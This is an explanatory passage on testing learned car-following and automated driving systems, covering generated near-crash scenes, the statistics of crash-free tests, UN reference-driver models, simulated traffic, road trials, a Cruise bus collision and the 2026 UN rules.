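Researchers can generate dangerous situations that recordings lack. *CriticalScenes* (Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang, 2026) turned ordinary nuScenes recordings into near-crashes. The program rebuilds a recorded street as an editable 3D scene and puts another vehicle either on a collision course with the car that made the recording or stationary in front of it. It then computes a path that avoids the collision by braking or swerving and renders matching camera images.

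The researchers obtained 188 usable situations from 53 recorded scenes. They further trained two existing planners, SparseDrive and UniAD, on 100 of these situations mixed with 100 ordinary scenes. They then ran each planner 2,000 times in NeuroNCAP, a separate closed-loop test that stages encounters with another vehicle. The table shows the percentage of runs that ended in a collision.

| Planner | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Vehicle from the side | All |
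|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDrive, before | 56.3 | 69.0 | 32.8 | 52.7 |
| SparseDrive, after | 19.7 | 50.6 | 14.4 | 28.2 |
| UniAD, before | 33.1 | 90.2 | 76.8 | 66.7 |
| UniAD, after | 23.1 | 94.0 | 78.4 | 65.2 |

SparseDrive's collision rate almost halved, while UniAD's barely changed. SparseDrive chooses among a fixed set of candidate paths, and Theocharous and colleagues had added nine evasive paths to the original 18. Before the new training, the extra paths raised the collision rate to 57%. The researchers suspect that having separate evasive paths made the new examples easier for SparseDrive to use, but they didn't test this.

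On 20 generated scenes that the researchers had held back, the average distance between UniAD's planned path and the safe one after 3 s fell from 16.8 m to 2.0 m, but this improvement almost disappeared once the planner had to act on its own outputs. SparseDrive moved slightly further from the safe paths but collided much less.

SparseDrive's improvement came with worse results in ordinary driving. On normal nuScenes recordings, its distance from the recorded path after 3 s rose from 0.95 m to 1.62 m, and the share of planned paths with a collision rose from 0.23% to 0.34%. The researchers also chose the training stage at which it did best in closed-loop driving, so the 28.2% may slightly overstate its performance.

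Both planners improved in situations with stationary vehicles, which are the most relevant to car following. But Theocharous and colleagues deliberately left out rear-end situations, so the training scenes contain no leader that brakes hard in the same lane. The planners could also swerve, which a car-following model can't do.

A car-following model would need much simpler generated data, because its inputs are a few numbers and not images. A program can draw short gaps and high closing speeds at random, as KIDL does, or make a simulated leader brake erratically. The reward-based training used erratic braking, and the follower it trained stopped safely behind a leader braking at 9 m/s². The generated values have to cover a wide enough range, however. KIDL's generated closing speeds stop at 5 m/s, but the three networks in the braking example begin to differ at 6 m/s.

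## How car-following models are tested before road use

A learned car-following model can work well in familiar traffic and fail in new situations, so developers test it in stages. They start with recorded traffic, which is inexpensive to use and carries no risk, and finish on public roads, where a mistake can injure people.

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out recordings | Accuracy on new samples of familiar driving | Errors that build up once the model drives |
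| Closed-loop simulation | Whether the model keeps clear of its leader in ordinary traffic | Rare events and other drivers' reactions |
| Chosen dangerous scenarios | Performance in specified emergencies | Emergencies that nobody specified |
| Search for failures | That a particular failure exists | How often it would happen |
| Hardware and track tests | Real delays, braking and sensor errors | Most combinations of speed, gap and weather |
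| Supervised road trials | Behaviour among real drivers | Rare crashes, and what the driver's takeovers prevented |
| Monitoring in service | Actual crash rates and unforeseen failures | Problems that have not yet occurred |

### Recordings and ordinary simulation

Held-out recordings are useful mainly for rejecting bad models. In their survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) found that researchers still evaluate driving models mostly by their errors against recordings, although these errors correlate poorly with how well the models drive in simulation.

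Closed-loop simulation adds the collision rate, but a model can avoid collisions without driving well. In a Waymo competition for simulated road users, a policy that never moves has no collisions, as Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?* They propose a score between 0 and 1 for how close each drive came to danger. It starts from a required safety time:

required time = reaction time + closing speed / available deceleration + allowance for uncertainty

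For a closing speed of 10 m/s, a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 6 m/s², the result is 2.7 s before the allowance is added. A network can adjust the typical value by up to a factor of two to suit the situation.

The score separates a narrow escape from a comfortable drive, but its training labels can miss dangerously short following gaps. They mark an interaction as critical only if the vehicles collide or one of them brakes or swerves unusually hard. A follower that stays 10 m behind its leader at 30 m/s and never has to brake hard therefore produces no critical label, even though its stopping margin would immediately show the danger.

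### What zero collisions can show

In FollowNet, three of the five models had no collisions in the 1,881 HighD test events. If each event has the same probability p of ending in a collision, the probability of seeing none in n events is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has no collisions in n test events, the highest collision probability per event that would still give at least a 5% chance of that result is about 3/n. A test of 1,881 events without a collision therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the collision rate is below about 1.6 per 1,000 events.

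The events last 15 s each and add up to 7.8 hours of driving. That is about 630 km at HighD's typical speed of 80 km/h, so the result can't rule out a collision rate of one every 210 km. A model could crash almost 4,000 times as often as human drivers, who crash once every 800,000 km, and still have a 5% chance of passing the test.

The next table gives the driving needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a model crashes no more often than people do.

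| Crashes during the test | Distance needed | Time at 80 km/h | Number of 15 s events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 million km | 30,000 hours | 7.2 million |
| 1 | 3.8 million km | 47,000 hours | 11.4 million |
| 2 | 5.0 million km | 63,000 hours | 15.1 million |

The human crash rate covers all kinds of crash, and only some of them involve hitting the vehicle ahead. A fair comparison for car following alone would use a lower human rate and so need more driving. Crashes are also rare in the recordings researchers might use to build a larger test. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* that even large studies of everyday driving contain few crashes and near-crashes among millions of recorded miles.

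The calculation also assumes that the test events are independent and representative of future driving. FollowNet leaves out cut-ins, so even seven million more events of the same kind wouldn't show how a model handles them. Strictly, the count also restarts from zero whenever the network's weights change, because the new version may fail where the old one didn't.

### Dangerous scenarios and the UN's model drivers

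Developers can simulate dangerous situations directly instead of driving millions of uneventful kilometres. They need a standard for passing the test, because no car can avoid every crash. A common solution is a reference driver, a simple model of an attentive person. If the reference driver would avoid the crash, the automated car has to avoid it too.

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021 (United Nations, 2020), uses this method for automated lane keeping systems, which steer and follow traffic in a motorway lane without constant supervision by the driver. Its reference drivers apply to three situations: another car cuts in, the leader brakes suddenly, or the leader changes lanes and reveals a stationary obstacle.

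The regulation contains two models. In the first, the driver takes 0.4 s to recognise the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. Braking then rises over 0.6 s to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². According to the text published by UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the international forum on vehicle rules, this driver can avoid hitting a vehicle ahead that brakes at up to 1 g when the time gap is 2 s.

In the calculation for 30 m/s, the leader stops in 46 m and the follower in 103 m, so a 60 m initial gap leaves about 3 m between them. A driver keeping the median human gap of 41.7 m would collide with the leader. The model's success therefore depends on keeping a longer gap than most drivers do.

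The second model also reacts after 0.75 s, but it varies how hard it brakes. It brakes at up to 4 m/s² as a precaution and at up to 6 m/s² when a collision is close. The deceleration builds up at 12.65 m/s³, so reaching 6 m/s² takes almost half a second.

### One cut-in, step by step

Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 m/s when a car 15 m ahead in the next lane, travelling at 20 m/s, starts to move into its lane. Both cars are 5 m long, and the other car is 1 m to the side and moving sideways at 1 m/s.

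The second model starts by checking whether the two cars' paths will meet. The other car needs 1 s to close the sideways distance. The automated car needs (15 + 5 + 5)/10 = 2.5 s to pass it completely, and the regulation adds 0.1 s. Because 1 s is less than 2.6 s, the model classifies the other car as a possible danger.

Next, the model calculates two distances from the closing speed of 10 m/s. Each contains the 7.5 m that the cars lose during the reaction time:

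safe distance = 7.5 + 10² / (2 × 4) = 20 m

unsafe distance = 7.5 + 10² / (2 × 6) = 15.8 m

Between these distances, the braking rises gradually from 4 to 6 m/s². The actual gap is shorter than both, so the model brakes at the full 6 m/s².

After the reaction time, 7.5 m of the gap is left. While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by another 4.5 m, to 3.0 m, and the closing speed falls to 8.6 m/s. The automated car would need 6.1 m to bring the closing speed to zero, so it hits the other car at a closing speed of about 6 m/s (22 km/h).

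The regulation classifies this crash as unpreventable. With a gap of 25 m, the model would avoid it even if it braked at only 4 m/s² throughout, and an approved system would have to avoid it too. If both models start to react at the same moment, the first needs a gap of 21.0 m, while the second needs 18.1 m at full braking. The first model can brake harder, but its extra 0.4 s adds 4 m to the gap it needs.

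An automated car can do better than either. With a delay of 0.1 s and immediate braking at 8 m/s², its gap would shrink by only 7.3 m, so it would avoid the crash from a starting gap of 15 m. A reference driver therefore sets a minimum standard, and a developer who aims no higher than that may accept crashes that the car could have avoided.

The second model also includes a precautionary check, which works like the stopping margin and assumes that the other vehicle might brake at 7 m/s². For two cars at a steady 30 m/s, the formula as printed requires some braking at any gap below about 75 m, or 2.5 s. At the median human gap, it requires braking at 3.3 m/s², even though the leader hasn't slowed. This would make the model unusable as everyday cruise control, but it is meant for deciding which emergencies a careful driver could have avoided.

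The precautionary check affects that decision. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compares the second model with three others, including RSS, the formal safe-distance rules. In that comparison, anticipation greatly reduced the number of crashes that counted as unpreventable, and the second model classified real traffic situations best. The researchers had developed that model themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

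### ISO 34502 and Waymo's attentive driver

ISO 34502, a 2022 international standard for scenario-based testing, follows the same principle. Engineers identify reasonably foreseeable situations, then use a model of a competent and careful driver to decide which crashes are preventable. The standard's example model comes from the same Japanese work as the UN's first model and uses essentially the same values: 0.4 s to recognise the risk, 0.75 s to react, and braking at 0.774 g.

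Waymo's reference driver model is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Its reaction time varies because it begins to respond when enough evidence has built up that the situation is no longer developing as expected. It therefore reacts sooner to a car that swerves across abruptly than to one that drifts over slowly.

Waymo tested this model and its own driving system in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes in Arizona. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's system avoided 75% when they took the role of the driver who had to respond to someone else's error. The comparison starts when the conflict is already developing, so it doesn't show how often the model or Waymo's system would get into such situations.

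Rahmani and colleagues describe evidence-accumulation models that reproduce the whole distribution of real drivers' response times, including the rare late responses that determine crash risk. A reference driver modeled as always attentive omits these late responses by design. This makes it a stricter standard than the average driver in an emergency, but it can't realistically represent drivers in the surrounding traffic.

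### Searching for failures

Search programs can find dangers that nobody thought of when writing a fixed list of scenarios. They vary a scenario and keep the changes that bring the car closer to a crash. Rahmani and colleagues describe several such programs. Adaptive stress testing trains a program to choose the most probable disturbances that cause a failure. AV-FUZZER uses a genetic algorithm to alter the movements of other vehicles. STRIVE searches within a learned model of traffic, which keeps the other vehicles' behaviour fairly realistic.

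For a car-following model, the search can be simple. A program can make the leader brake at 3 m/s², then 3.5 m/s² and so on, at many speeds and gaps. This would quickly show how the three networks in the earlier braking example differ.

Finding a failure doesn't show how likely it is. A program may also find a crash that is possible only because of a simulator error, or one that requires absurd driving by the other vehicle. Strict realism requirements reduce that problem but can exclude real dangers that look strange.

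To estimate a crash rate, researchers have to weight each dangerous scenario by how often it occurs. Suppose dangerous braking by the leader happens in one of every 100,000 ordinary 15 s events. Engineers simulate 1,000 such cases, and the follower collides in 40. The estimated rate is:

0.04 × 1/100,000 = 4 collisions per 10 million events

At 80 km/h, the estimated rate is one collision every 830,000 km, about the same as for human drivers. The engineers obtained this estimate from just over four hours of simulated driving. If dangerous braking is five times as common as the estimate assumes, the rate becomes one collision every 170,000 km. The frequency of dangerous braking has to be measured from recordings of real traffic, not from the simulation. The estimate also leaves out collisions with causes other than dangerous braking.

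### Simulated drivers are car-following models too

Rahmani and colleagues report that the popular simulators SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically control the vehicles around the tested car with simple rules, such as the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), or by replaying recorded paths. A test of one car-following model therefore often depends on a second one that controls the surrounding vehicles.

In a test, the controlled car might slow from 30 to 20 m/s at 5 m/s², with another car 30 m behind it at the same initial speed. If the rear car replays a recording in which nobody slowed, it hits the controlled car after 4 s, a false crash that occurs because the replay cannot react. If an IDM controls the rear car, it starts braking immediately because the formula has no reaction time, so the test can miss a crash that would happen with a real driver. A driver who responded 1 s late with the same braking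 would lose 10 m of the gap, and a distracted one who responded 3 s late would lose all 30 m.

Training the simulated drivers on recordings doesn't fully solve this, because a recording can't show how the same driver would have reacted if the car ahead had braked harder. Rahmani and colleagues consider this limitation a problem for nearly all the methods they review. They suggest collecting data in which automated cars deliberately vary their behaviour and record how people respond.

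In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) tested how far simulated drivers can be trusted. They fitted several models to the HighD dataset and ran them on a simulated three-lane highway. The mismatch in the table is the average difference between the simulated and recorded distributions of speed, acceleration, distance to the vehicle ahead and relative speed. A mismatch of 0 means the distributions are identical.

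| Simulated driver | Crash rate | Rate of leaving the road | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | 0% | 0% | 0.23 |
| IDM | 0.06% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Feedforward network | 63.1% | 75.4% | 0.03 |
| Network that predicts a distribution | 49.4% | 41.2% | 0.10 |
| Attention-based network | 44.6% | 5.0% | 0.15 |
| Random accelerations | 90.8% | 52.2% | 0.05 |

The feedforward network matched the recorded distributions best but crashed in most runs. Random accelerations also matched them better than the IDM did. One reason a model can match the distributions and still crash is that the comparison treats each quantity separately. A simulation can have realistic shares of short gaps and high closing speeds but combine the two far too often. The simulated drivers also change lanes, so their crash rates aren't comparable with FollowNet's.

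Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an automated car among each kind of simulated driver, and tested it among all the others. For the tests, they fitted new versions of the drivers to separate recordings. No measure of realism consistently identified the drivers that were most useful for training. When the surrounding cars used the IDM, the car trained among IDM drivers scored lower than cars trained among five other kinds of driver, including all three neural networks.

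Cars trained among the rule-based drivers generally did worse when tested among the network-controlled drivers. The researchers suspect that training among difficult drivers makes a car more robust, but only up to a point, because training among drivers that accelerated at random gave poor results. However, crash-prone simulated drivers make crash-rate estimates unreliable, since many of their crashes would never happen on a road. A simulator that is useful for training may therefore be unsuitable for the final test.

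Engineers can repeat a test with several kinds of simulated driver. If a model passes only with drivers simulated by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), the result depends on how cautiously those drivers behave. If it fails only when a simulated driver does something impossible, the failure may not matter. These comparisons do not show that any of the simulated drivers responds as a person would.

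### Hardware and the test track

Simulations often give the model exact gaps and speeds and apply its output immediately. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real control computer to a simulated car, which reveals delays and software errors without putting anyone at risk. A track test adds real brakes, tyres and sensors.

The response delay assumed in a simulation can by itself change the result. The production cruise controls tested at AstaZero took at least 1.7 s to respond to speed changes. In the motorway example, a 1.7 s delay would require a gap of almost 70 m, compared with about 22 m for a 0.1 s delay. A simulation that assumed 0.1 s would not have shown the need for the larger gap. However, the AstaZero measurements come from ordinary following, and a separate emergency-braking system may react faster.

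Track tests are too few to establish a low failure rate. If a car stops successfully in all 20 identical runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. With 60 runs, the limit is about 5%. Track tests are more useful for checking the simulator. If the simulated car brakes 0.3 s earlier than the real one, engineers can correct the simulation before running thousands more cases.

### The Nashville trial

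The largest road trial of learned car-following controllers took place in November 2022. The CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and carmakers, put 100 cars with experimental cruise control into morning rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. The consortium wanted to smooth stop-and-go waves and save fuel. Cameras above the road recorded the effect on other traffic.

The researchers used reinforcement learning to train networks in simulation to follow lead vehicles recorded on the same highway. Rewarding fuel savings can encourage a follower to drop far behind or brake too late, so the researchers set minimum and maximum gaps that varied with the traffic situation.

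In most of the cars, the learned controller adjusted the target speed and gap setting of the factory cruise control rather than operating the brakes directly. The cruise control still controlled the following distance itself. A human driver in every car could take over at any time.

These safeguards were sensible, but the factory system would have prevented many unsafe commands from reaching the brakes, and the driver could have corrected others. The trial is good evidence that a learned controller can work in real traffic with such safeguards, but it doesn't show that the same network would be safe without them.

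The cars also drove too short a distance for a crash-free test to provide much evidence of safety. Even if each had driven 200 km a day for five days, the total would have been 100,000 km, in which human drivers would be expected to have about 0.1 crashes.

Takeovers happen more often than crashes, so they provide more data, but they are harder to interpret. A nervous driver may take over when the car would have stopped in time, and an inattentive driver may miss a situation that required a takeover. Engineers can simulate what would have happened without the takeover, but the simulation again requires a model of how other drivers would have reacted.

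### Cruise's collision with an articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car ran into the back of a city bus in San Francisco at about 10 mph (16 km/h). The car had no passengers, and nobody was injured. The bus had pulled out ahead of the car and then slowed, which is a common situation in car following.

Cruise reported the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, as a recall of the software in 300 vehicles. The software could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles, which have two sections joined by a flexible connection. According to Cruise, the car first detected both sections of the bus. The rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one, but the software kept predicting the front section's path and predicted that the rear would follow it. The car responded to this prediction instead of the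 rear section's actual slowing, and it braked too late.

A car-following model or safety filter that took the predicted motion as input would have failed in the same way, however well the model had learned to keep a gap. A separate check on the measured distance to the nearest surface would probably have braked earlier. A test that supplies the exact gap therefore covers only part of the system.

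The case also shows that monitoring can help correct errors that earlier driving did not resolve. A month before the collision, Cruise had announced that its cars had driven a million miles without anyone at the wheel, but that was not enough to reveal and correct the error with this combination of vehicle shape, view and braking. After the crash, Cruise identified the error and updated its whole fleet within two days.

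Large fleets also collect statistics quickly. A hundred cars each driving 300 km a day would cover the 2.4 million km in the earlier table in 80 days. But other road users bear part of the risk while the company collects this evidence, so monitoring can't replace the earlier stages.

### The rules in late 2026

The UN forum adopted its first rules for fully automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force, but a UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expected them to take effect in January 2027.

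The rules combine most of the stages described above. According to the summary of UNECE's *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, run a safety management system, and monitor and report on vehicles after their release. They must also present a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the January draft set no single performance figure that systems must meet to pass.

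An automated system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). The draft guidance lets manufacturers choose how to demonstrate this. A British proposal of May 2026, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), mentions both reference drivers and approaches based on the car's behaviour. Another proposed amendment to the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that no single approach is presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore judge the same 15 m cut-in by different standards, as long as each explains its choice.

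CTV News reports that countries in a 1958 agreement will recognise one another's approvals under the rules. The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a 1998 agreement, which doesn't provide for mutual recognition. That vote commits each country to consider the rules in its own legal process, but doesn't by itself change its law.

| Jurisdiction | Main requirements |
|---|---|
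| EU | Approval before sale, under the EU's own rules from 2022 for fully automated vehicles |
| UK | Authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, with the full system planned for the second half of 2027 |
| US | No federal approval of driving software before use; manufacturers certify their own vehicles, report certain crashes and recall defects |

The European Union's 2022 rules require tests as well as documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios, and they set parameters for those scenarios. The British act requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the US, states can add their own permits, as California does for driverless cars.

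Many learned car-following models will first appear in driver-assistance systems, which the new UN rules don't cover. UN Regulation 171 applies instead to these systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. That regulation makes the driver responsible at all times, so approval under it is not evidence that the model can keep a safe gap without supervision.

Regulators can't examine every decision a network might make. Under Regulation 157, the manufacturer explains its safety concept and how each input affects the system, and the authority checks these claims through documents, audits and selected tests. If the system continues to learn, the manufacturer must also document how it processes the data. Approval therefore depends largely on the quality of the manufacturer's evidence, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the system's safety throughout its life. The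 FIA, the international motoring federation, describes the new UN rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) as the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation of this technology".
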